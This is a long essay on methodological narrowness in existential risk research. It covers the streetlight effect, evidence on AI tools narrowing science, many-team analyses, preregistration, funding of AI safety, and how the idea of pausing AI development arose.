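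Existential risk researchers who reuse one list of hazards face the same problem. Climate scientists found out within about fifteen years that coal use and energy prices had departed from the scenario, but existential risk researchers get no such correction to a list of ways to go extinct.

### Rewards for hard work

Economics has been accused of choosing questions to fit its methods. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, Akerlof (2020) argues that the profession rewards "hard" work, based on numbers and equations, over "soft" work, and therefore ignores important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. Akerlof won the Nobel prize in economics in 2001, so this criticism comes from a successful member of the profession.

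*Sins of Omission* (Akerlof 2017), the slides for a talk in Edinburgh, describes economists' neglect of important subjects as a multi-tasking problem. If a job has two parts and the employer rewards only one, people neglect the other. Economists are supposed to be rigorous and to work on things that matter, but referees can judge rigour much more easily than importance. Akerlof thinks motivation is one of the subjects that suffer. Standard models assume that people maximise utility or profit, while he thinks people also act on the stories they are telling themselves at the time, which are hard to put into an equation.

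He also blames pride, since economists like being more rigorous than anthropologists, and he thinks the profession attracts people who already prefer hard work to important work. If he is right about that, reform will be slow even if journals change their rules within a year, because the profession will still be made up largely of the people it has already attracted.

Akerlof argues from experience, and nobody has a neutral list of important topics against which to count the omissions. His argument still fits existential risk research rather well, because the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on whether outcomes are observable. If anything, it should be stronger where they aren't, since referees who can't check whether an estimate is right can judge only its workmanship. Also, when economists ignore a question about status or belief, a sociologist may well be studying it, whereas few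 people outside existential risk research will pick up a question about human extinction that the field has dropped.

Machine learning has converged on the transformer, an architecture that researchers first built for translation and that most leading systems now use. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) note that this lets specialists in computer vision read papers on language without years of extra training. But they worry about path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to try. Networks whose artificial neurons fire in bursts, as biological ones do, use much less energy, and people have proposed them since the 1990s. They never caught on, largely because they don't run well on standard hardware. They might not have worked better, but they never got an equal trial.

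### Searching where the data are

Data can similarly steer people away from the best option. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), the economists Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso, Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero had groups of people search among options of unknown value and told some groups the true value of one option. When that option was moderately good, these groups were less likely to find the best one than groups without data. The effect is named after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

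People in such an experiment can all choose sensibly and still miss the best option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five boxes contain $20, $30, $40, $60 and $100, and everyone learns which one holds the $60. The other four hold $47.50 on average, so anyone with a single choice should take the $60. But if all five people do that, nobody finds the $100. Without the information, they would have spread out across the boxes, and once one of them found the $100, the others could have chosen that box too.

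Existential risk research doesn't fit the simple version of the streetlight effect, in which researchers study whatever has the most data. Asteroids have by far the best data of any hazard the field studies, but its largest donor put most of its money into AI, where there was hardly any data. A defender could fairly cite this as evidence that expected value reasoning can draw people away from the topics with the best data. The effect may still operate within each topic. For example, pandemic researchers might model infections and neglect the breakdown of public order because they have records only of infections.

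### Whether AI tools narrow science

The largest recent studies of how a new tool affects the topics scientists study are about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and a panel of experts largely agreed with its choices. They then represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely batches of papers were spread.

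Hao and colleagues found that batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of some two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, so individuals had a strong incentive to adopt a tool associated with a narrower range of research. Of the explanations the researchers tried, data availability fitted best, while funding priorities and a topic's original popularity made little difference.

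The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. People often retell it as a finding that AI has shrunk science by that much, and the paper's summary encourages this misreading. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so if scientists wrote them in addition to their usual work, science as a whole might not have narrowed at all. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

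*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) classified the methods in 227 million works from 46 fields and likewise found that research using AI clusters in fewer topics. This research also relies on conventional statistical frameworks, and journals retract it more often in most fields. By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel in the ideas they combine and the objects they study. These results contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because a novel paper can still address a crowded topic.

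*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whole disciplines by measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the overlap changed little after language models became popular in late 2022. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, but that trend had begun years earlier, as researchers converged on deep learning.

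Bekkerman and colleagues found that an apparent sharp fall in topic diversity in the health and life sciences after 2022, which a critic of AI would expect, was largely due to standard wording. Many of the phrases that papers shared came from passages about licensing, open-source disclosures and author contributions, which had spread as biomedical papers moved towards a uniform format. When the researchers removed 105 of these phrases, most of the decline disappeared. Someone who measured diversity in existential risk research by comparing texts could easily mistake standard wording for a loss of ideas, for example if a new rule required papers to state their assumptions.

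AI tools may widen or narrow a search depending on how capable they are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it, and only very capable AI leads them to explore unfamiliar ones.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that if AI draws attention to questions that computers handle well, people working on important problems with little data will be at a disadvantage. This warning seems the most relevant to existential risk. A simpler danger is that everyone asks the same few models for ideas. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime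 numbers. They got Euclid's every time, although mathematicians know at least 200. Asked a hundred times to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of those on Wikipedia's list, and Einstein most often. If twenty research groups each asked such a model for neglected routes to catastrophe, they might all get much the same list. Kirsten and colleagues found that explicitly asking for alternatives recovered only some of the missing variety.

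### Whether varied methods replicate better

A narrow range of topics wouldn't make the answers wrong. The most direct evidence on wrong answers comes from *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), by Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans. They checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene against the results of a large programme that had tested thousands of drugs on human cells in a uniform way.

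Claims from a single paper agreed with the programme 19% more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers 45.5% more often. Danchev and colleagues then looked at the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Claims from independent teams with more varied methods agreed with the programme more often than claims from centralised communities, where the same authors kept appearing and used similar methods.

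The study found the pattern that the arithmetic of correlated error predicts in real science, not just in simulation, but the finding is a correlation. A strong effect shows up whichever method people use, so it may attract independent teams because it is real. The study also doesn't fully separate the effect of varied methods from that of independent authors, since the two tend to occur together. A field that kept one method but had more unconnected groups might get part of the benefit.

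The check was the same standardised experiment for every drug. Varied methods produced the more reliable claims, but researchers could discover this only because they had a common test. Existential risk researchers could also work in independent teams, but they can't run a common test of their claims, at least not for the probability of extinction.

An experiment with language models suggests that the benefits of variety may take time to appear. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. Each group trained for ten rounds on its own pooled output, and after each round the researchers tested how well the models predicted real text from Wikipedia. The single model did best at first because it had seen all the data, but its performance fell quickly, and the group of four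 did best over the full ten rounds.

Researchers who learn mainly from one another's estimates are in a slightly similar position, but people can also observe the world directly. Hodel and West measured the decline against the original text.

### What many teams see in one dataset

Another kind of study holds the data fixed and lets the methods vary. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The 29 teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Analysts' expertise and prior beliefs didn't explain the spread.

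Later studies in other fields found much the same:

- **Brain imaging.** Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on scans of 108 people. No two teams processed the data in the same way, and on average a fifth of them disagreed with the majority's verdict.
- **Social science.** Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reached opposite conclusions, and more than 95% of the variation in their numbers remained unexplained after the organisers had coded every decision they could identify.
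- **Ecology.** Elliot Gould and colleagues (2025) gave 174 teams data on blue tits, on eucalyptus seedlings, or both. Most found that nestlings with more siblings grew less, though by very different amounts. For the seedlings, the average effect was close to zero, with significant results in both directions.

If the football study had used a single agreed method, readers would have seen one odds ratio and one margin of error. That margin would have accounted for chance in which matches were sampled, but not for how much the result depends on which analyst did the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sampling gives an estimate a standard error of 2 points and that reasonable choices of method add an independent error of the same size. The combined standard error is then about 2.8 points, but researchers who all make the same choices will report 2.

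Some of the teams will have made mistakes, so a wide spread of results may reflect bad work as well as hidden uncertainty. Comparing results by statistical significance can also exaggerate disagreement, because two nearly identical estimates can fall on either side of the threshold. In the brain study, the teams' underlying maps of activity were often similar even when their conclusions differed. Maya Mathur and colleagues similarly pointed out that nearly all the estimates in the immigration study were small.

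The best evidence for common standards comes from a study in finance. In *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld et al., 2024), 164 teams tested six hypotheses about trading on a European futures market. Their results varied considerably, and more than the participants expected. But the variation was smaller among analyses that others could reproduce, and it shrank as the teams received anonymous comments from reviewers and then saw the five papers the reviewers had rated highest.

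People may have corrected errors in response to reviewers' comments, and they may also have copied the best-rated papers after seeing them. Correction and copying are hard to tell apart here because nobody knows the right answers to the six hypotheses. In the persuasion tournament on existential risk, by contrast, months of argument left the forecasters about as far apart as before. Even if they had converged, that alone would not have shown that they were closer to the truth.

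Existential risk researchers could run a many-team study quite cheaply. Ten groups could each estimate the deaths from a given nuclear war using the same evidence, such as data on soot from burning cities and the world's food stocks. The spread of their estimates would indicate how uncertain the answer is, even though no outcome will ever show which group was right. But the spread would only be a lower limit on the uncertainty, because all ten groups could share a false assumption.

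### Standards that improved answers

Clinical trial registration is probably the clearest case of a common rule that made a science more reliable. A researcher who measures 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the usual 5% level. Registration requires her to name the main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit. From 2000 on, 2 of 25 did.

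Other things changed over those years, including the standard of care that a new drug had to beat. But 12 of the later trials found a benefit on some outcome other than the main one, so several of them might well have looked like successes without registration.

Preregistration carries over easily to existential risk research, because it doesn't depend on observing a catastrophe and leaves researchers free to choose their methods. A researcher comparing the IPCC's attention to high warming with its probability could announce beforehand which probability curve she will use, which chapters she will search and whether "RCP8.5" counts as a mention of 4 °C. Most of the objections to Jehn and colleagues were about such choices. Registration wouldn't have shown which choices were right, but readers would have known that Jehn and colleagues hadn't made them to suit the result.

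Asteroid researchers have agreed on scales for the hazard itself. The Torino scale, for the public, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. The Palermo scale, for specialists, compares an object with the ordinary risk from everything of its size or larger:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [chance of impact ÷ (yearly background rate × years until impact)]

Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years, and objects at least that large hit about once in 10,000 years. The background chance over 20 years is 0.2%, so the risk from this asteroid is five times the background risk, which gives it a Palermo value of 0.7. An astronomer who finds a new object can use this value to judge immediately whether other astronomers should spend telescope time on it.

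In early 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, which put the asteroid at 3 on the Torino scale. This common scale helped direct observatories around the world to follow it, and within weeks their measurements had lowered the estimate almost to zero. No other existential hazard combines a known background rate, a well-understood theory and new measurements every clear night. For engineered pandemics or AI, nobody has the background rate needed to calculate a Palermo value.

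The IPCC's separate scales for likelihood and confidence are the most promising of these standards for a field with poor data. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "unlikely" at most 33%. The scales let thousands of authors from different disciplines describe their findings in comparable terms, and they let readers see where the evidence is thin. Jehn and colleagues mention that the IPCC's fifth assessment noted how rare estimates of the total impacts of warming above 3 °C were.

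However, David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that members of the public took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%, and that printing the numbers next to the words helped. An event with a 20% chance also counts as "unlikely", which readers may take to mean they can ignore it.

Existential risk researchers could adopt the confidence ratings more or less as they are, since these describe the evidence and don't require an outcome. The likelihood scale would need rebuilding because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. That term would apply equally to the tournament superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by AI (0.38%) and by engineered pathogens (0.01%).

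## What the field itself has studied and left out

Existential risk researchers don't agree on what belongs to the field, which makes their work harder to map. They publish about 150 papers a year, so mapping should otherwise be easier than in other sciences, where the studies that measured narrowing used millions of papers.

### Deciding what counts

In 2017 a group based at the Cambridge centre began a bibliography that anyone could help compile. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues describe in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* how they searched a large academic database for phrases such as "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world". Volunteers read the abstracts and marked each as relevant or irrelevant.

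By August 2018, 5,961 abstracts had at least two readers. At least one reader called 1,722 of these relevant, but a second reader agreed in only 628 cases. Readers agreed most about biotechnology, and more than average about AI, climate change, pandemics and threats from space. They agreed no more than average about war, volcanoes and collapsing ecosystems. Shackelford and colleagues warn that researchers could marginalise these less distinctive risks. They add that the distinctive risks may simply be bigger, and that their volunteers weren't a random sample. Eight of the 19 most active volunteers worked at the Cambridge centre.

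Volunteers were also instructed to leave out work about fiction, art or religion, but to include philosophical arguments about the value of future lives. This makes sense for people who hoped to build a database of each risk's probability and impact, but anyone who used the bibliography to count disciplines would find very little by literary scholars, whatever they had written.

Shackelford and colleagues then trained a program on the volunteers' answers and had it email them promising new papers every month. At its most inclusive setting, it found about 96% of the papers that people had called relevant. This saves a lot of reading, but a program trained this way will also miss the kinds of papers its trainers overlooked. If volunteers had rarely marked studies of past famines as relevant, the program would rarely suggest them. The website partly guarded against this by showing people other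 abstracts in random order.

### What the papers are about

Florian Jehn, who led the counts of temperatures in climate reports, has since studied his own field in a similar way. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) collected 3,437 documents containing the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They grouped documents that cited the same references and discarded the irrelevant groups, which left ten clusters.

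About a quarter of each year's publications are on AI, and nearly as many are on climate change. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and very few publications cover asteroids or collapsing ecosystems. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications, and hardly any authors work outside the OECD. Judging by first names, about three-quarters of the authors are men, as are the ten most prolific.

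The true share for AI is probably higher than a quarter, because much of the technical work appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which academic databases don't cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found only a small fraction of such research appeared through academic channels.

These figures support Cremer and Kemp less than one might expect. General concepts and governance dominated the literature between 2000 and 2010, but researchers have since spread out over more topics. One newer cluster, which began in 2015, studies how to feed people after a volcanic eruption or nuclear war has dimmed the sun. Its topics include protein from microbes, food from leaves and how an island like New Zealand would cope. One of the two papers that most of this work builds on compares the cost-effectiveness of different foods, so in this case the shared toolkit helped researchers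 study a question that few people had asked. But the cluster isn't diverse in other ways, since a small group writes most of the papers and about 85% of the authors are men.

The field had also studied at least one question of the kind that Cremer and Kemp found missing from it. In 2013, Seth Baum and two colleagues examined how a social collapse could set off a termination shock, eight years before *Democratising Risk* used the same danger as an example.

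However, Jehn and colleagues sorted papers by topic, and the criticism is about methods. Someone can write about volcanoes and rank them by expected value, or write about AI after interviewing engineers. Researchers could therefore study many topics with the same methods, and if they studied only a few, that wouldn't prove their methods were the cause.

Readers might suspect the review of leaning towards the critics, because Kemp co-wrote it and Jehn signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. But the review was funded by Open Philanthropy, which had put more money into AI than into any other hazard. The review recommends more research on topics other than AI, so in this case at least, the donor funded work that questioned its priorities.

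### Why a topic might be missing

A gap in the research can have at least three causes. If the field's methods don't suit some topics, the missing ones should be those that are hard to model or quantify. If nobody has been willing to fund the work, it should appear when a new donor does. If researchers considered a topic and concluded that it matters less than others, someone should have written down the reasons, and the judgement should change when the evidence does.

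The field's limited attention to asteroids seems to reflect reasoned judgement. Jehn and colleagues point to research showing that a large impact is unlikely any time soon and would have effects similar to those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. The field's methods would not prevent it from studying asteroids more, since no other hazard has better data.

Ecosystem collapse is a better candidate for the toolkit explanation. It would probably harm people through many separate losses, such as pollinators, fisheries and soil, so a researcher looking for one lethal mechanism might miss it. But Jehn and colleagues suggest that ecologists were already studying catastrophic outcomes before anyone used the term "existential risk", and had no need to adopt it. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to check whether those ecologists follow the damage as far as famine and war.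 If they do, existential risk researchers only need to read their work. Otherwise, nobody is studying how the loss of species could lead to famine and war.

Nuclear war fits none of the three explanations well, because the research exists. Climate scientists have modelled the soot a nuclear war would produce, and others have used their results to estimate the resulting famine. This work began long before 2002, and most of it neither uses the field's vocabulary nor cites its papers, so a search for that vocabulary misses most of it. Officials haven't forgotten the subject either, since nuclear war accounts for 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library, according to a study that Jehn and colleagues cite.

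Researchers who use the toolkit could also have deliberately left nuclear war to others. Effective altruists favour neglected problems, and by that standard a topic with decades of research behind it is less attractive than a new one. Leaving it to others would then be both a reasoned judgement and an effect of the toolkit, so the explanations can overlap.

During the 2020 pandemic, publications on pandemics increased, while publications in every other cluster held steady or declined. Researchers in the field can therefore switch quickly from one hazard to another, though they may well take their old methods with them.

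### How AI safety researchers work

AI safety is the field's largest branch, and several groups have studied the people in it. One group is Ahmed and colleagues, whose ethnography Navaie used to support his code. Their paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how effective altruism, existential risk research and AI safety grew into one community. It describes four ways the community develops and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

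No one has to adopt a toolkit to get career advice from the forum, practise forecasting or enter a prize competition. But a student who does all three will be used to stating credences long before she publishes anything. An anthropology student learns to distrust credences in much the same way, from her teachers and journals. Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth without comparing it closely with others, so their account explains how a toolkit could spread but can't show that AI safety is more uniform than other fields.

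Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh formed a different impression in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers and found much work on practical problems with current systems, such as how to make them harder to fool with misleading inputs. AI safety looked to them like an extension of ordinary safety engineering, and they thought that tying it to existential risk could put people off.

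The two accounts cover largely different work, so they conflict less than they seem to. A review of peer-reviewed papers leaves out most of what people post on forums, and an ethnography of the forums leaves out engineers who have never visited one. The accounts also rest on different definitions of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favour a simple definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they point out that people in the field often talk as if AI safety were only about catastrophes caused by future systems. A study of biased hiring software counts as AI safety only under the broader definition. So people who disagree about whether AI safety is narrow or broad may agree about every paper and differ only in how they use the term.

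The most detailed evidence about methods comes from a study of one technique. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated why researchers who try to protect people from AI so rarely study people. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied how people and AI systems affect each other ("sociotechnical" research), 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical questions.

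Every group wanted to do more research with human participants than it did. This may not reflect suppressed demand, because survey respondents can say they want more of something without giving anything up, and the same people might also have wanted to do more of everything else. Bo and colleagues asked how useful other methods were, but they didn't report a similar gap for them.

Participants rated how useful various methods would be against four risks, including human extinction. For serious current harms, sociotechnical researchers rated methods with human participants 0.74 points above methods without them. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, and it fell by another 0.33 points for future harms. By these estimates, technical researchers still preferred methods with human participants by about 0.4 points for serious current harms, but by only about 0.1 for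 serious future ones, such as extinction.

Some of that drop is sensible, since researchers can't study an extinction with human participants. But they can test whether an AI system helps a novice plan dangerous laboratory work, or whether people notice when a system misleads them, and both bear on how a catastrophe might begin. Several technical researchers in the interviews were unhappy with benchmarks, the standard tests that score an AI system automatically. One complained that people invent an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as a measure of goodness.

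When participants rated what had stopped them from doing such research, from 0 for no effect to 4 for a large one, practical obstacles came out ahead:

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about the methods | 1.6 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

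These averages are evidence against the idea that most people in AI safety reject such methods on principle. Training still makes a difference, since technical researchers rated uncertainty about the methods at 1.9 and sociotechnical researchers rated it at 0.9. Individual experiences can also differ from the averages. One doctoral student planned to hide the work they considered important in a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research, because their supervisor cared only about benchmarks. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with people because she expected colleagues to dismiss such studies as "'woman' research".

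Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference that tries to bring the two communities together, and over 90% of the respondents were in North America or Europe. People who see no point in human research probably didn't volunteer for an interview about it. Bo and colleagues infer that the divide is wider than they measured, which seems likely. They also disclose that they all do research with human participants.

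### Where the money comes from

One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, so a funder could support 300 of them for the cost of the brain study. A funder that judged applicants by papers per dollar would almost never support research with people, even if everyone on the panel admired it.

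*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a forum post that compiles 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, has the most recent figures on who funds AI safety. It records about $764 million in individual grants. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor in the early years. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and committed $55 million to a new policy centre at Georgetown University in 2019. These two grants equal two-thirds of the $128 million that the post records for 2014 to 2019.

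According to the post, governments have given more than philanthropists since about 2023. Five public sources (two British, one Canadian, one American and one Australian) account for about $309 million, or 40% of the total since 2005. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reorganised into 13 funds that other donors can join.

The shift is probably real, but the post may exaggerate it because it counts only grants the author could list individually. Subtracting the other periods from the total leaves about $59 million for 2020 and 2021 together, yet the post also reports that Open Philanthropy spent $81.7 million on technical safety in 2021 alone. The list evidently misses a good deal of philanthropic money. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own researchers. That spending helps explain why papers on the inner workings of neural networks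 increased from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, even though the post records only about $1 million in grants for that work.

Having more funders doesn't necessarily lead to a wider range of research methods. Bo and colleagues cite two grant programmes aimed mainly at technical work, one run by OpenAI and the other by Britain's AI Security Institute. A sociologist who reads either announcement can see that it isn't meant for her, so she doesn't apply, and the funder never learns what she would have proposed.

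A funder can impose its methods even while asking for criticism. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change its mind about the future of AI. It published its own probabilities and tied the largest prizes to how much an entry changed them. The offer was generous and open-minded, but an entrant who thought such probabilities meaningless would have had to supply a better one to win. The exchange's collapse that November ended the fund and forced some researchers to return grants, which shows another danger of relying on a few donors.

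In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for "worldview diversification", in which a donor who can't tell which of several outlooks is right puts substantial money behind each. One of his reasons was that each extra dollar spent on one outlook tends to achieve less than the last. Pluralists argue for hedging in nearly the same words. But Karnofsky was writing about broad choices, such as whether to help people alive now, animals or future generations. A donor could follow his advice, give a third of the money to protecting future generations and still expect every applicant for that money to estimate a probability.

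A donor may have good reasons not to diversify further. Staff can judge only proposals they understand, so funding archaeology without an archaeologist on the panel would be close to choosing at random. A donor who believes that AI is ten times as dangerous as anything else also has to weigh variety against spending less on AI. Neither reason would justify ruling out archaeology permanently, because a donor can hire an archaeologist to review proposals.

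### Who asked about slowing down AI

In a comment on the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, Gideon Futerman gave an example of what the field had missed by being narrow. He was willing to bet that a community actively discussing both geoengineering and AI would have explored pausing or stopping the development of artificial general intelligence much earlier. The comparison makes sense because geoengineering scholars had argued about bans for years. In January 2022, a group of them launched a public campaign for governments to agree never to use solar geoengineering.

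The idea of stopping AI is older than the field. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that humanity should give up some research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. Bostrom took up the question two years later in the paper that founded the field. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and recommended differential technological development instead. In 2015 Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy included giving up the technology in a long survey of possible responses to the risk from advanced AI. So researchers had asked the question from the beginning, but for two decades few studied it in depth.

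Katja Grace did the most to change this inside the community. Few people were more typical users of the toolkit. She ran AI Impacts, best known for surveying machine learning researchers about when advanced AI would arrive, and had earlier worked on the kind of probabilistic reasoning found in the doomsday argument. In December 2022 she published a long essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She complained that people who feared AI could kill everyone had barely considered not building it, and went through their objections that slowing down was hopeless, would antagonise AI researchers, and would let less careful people take the lead. She also listed technologies that people had slowed down or given up, including human cloning and geoengineering.

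On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's president was Max Tegmark, the physicist who, with Bostrom, had found the gap in the collider argument. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written two chapters of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote in *Time* that a pause wasn't enough and that governments should shut down all such work indefinitely.

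Some of the best-known critics with other methods objected to the letter calling for a pause. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who replied that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing. They wanted regulation, but not for the letter's reasons. A field with more people like them would probably have discussed restraint sooner, though it might not have called for a pause.

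Thus, when Futerman made his bet a few months after the open letter, the people who had done the most to put a pause on the agenda were mainly toolkit users or computer scientists. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" shows that people inside the industry had taken up the question of pace, but it came out in July 2026, much too late to be evidence of who raised the question first.

The toolkit may still have caused some delay. Grace's complaint was about her own community, and it matches the critics' charge of technological determinism. But expected value reasoning seems an unlikely cause, because it can favour work on a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, that a pause would halve this, and that a $50 million campaign has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing the pause about. On average, the campaign would save 200,000 of the eight billion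 people now alive, at $250 each. Anyone who took such calculations seriously had a strong reason to look into a pause, unless a failed campaign would make things worse. People seem to have stayed away because they judged the odds of success to be far lower, and for a long time few people examined that judgement.

That judgement may have been reasonable for much of the period. In 2015 it would have been hard to say which systems a pause should cover. By March 2023 there was an obvious cutoff, and ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. But interest in policy had started to grow before ChatGPT. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, and ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of 2022.

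Money may also have played a part. The field's largest donor had given OpenAI $30 million, and many safety researchers worked for AI companies or hoped to. A campaign to stop those companies would have been awkward for both the donor and these researchers. That is a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that anyone turned down a proposal to study a pause.

Jehn and colleagues' review also raises a difficulty for Futerman's version of events. Geoengineering is the most common theme in the review's governance cluster, and John Halstead, Futerman's opponent in the same thread, had written about it in 2018. So the field already had some people working on geoengineering and others working on AI. They may not have talked to each other much. If so, a shared seminar would have been an easier remedy than a new toolkit. To find out how much of the delay was due to habit, someone could read what the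 field published on AI between 2002 and 2022 and count how many authors argued that slowing AI down was impossible and how many just assumed it.
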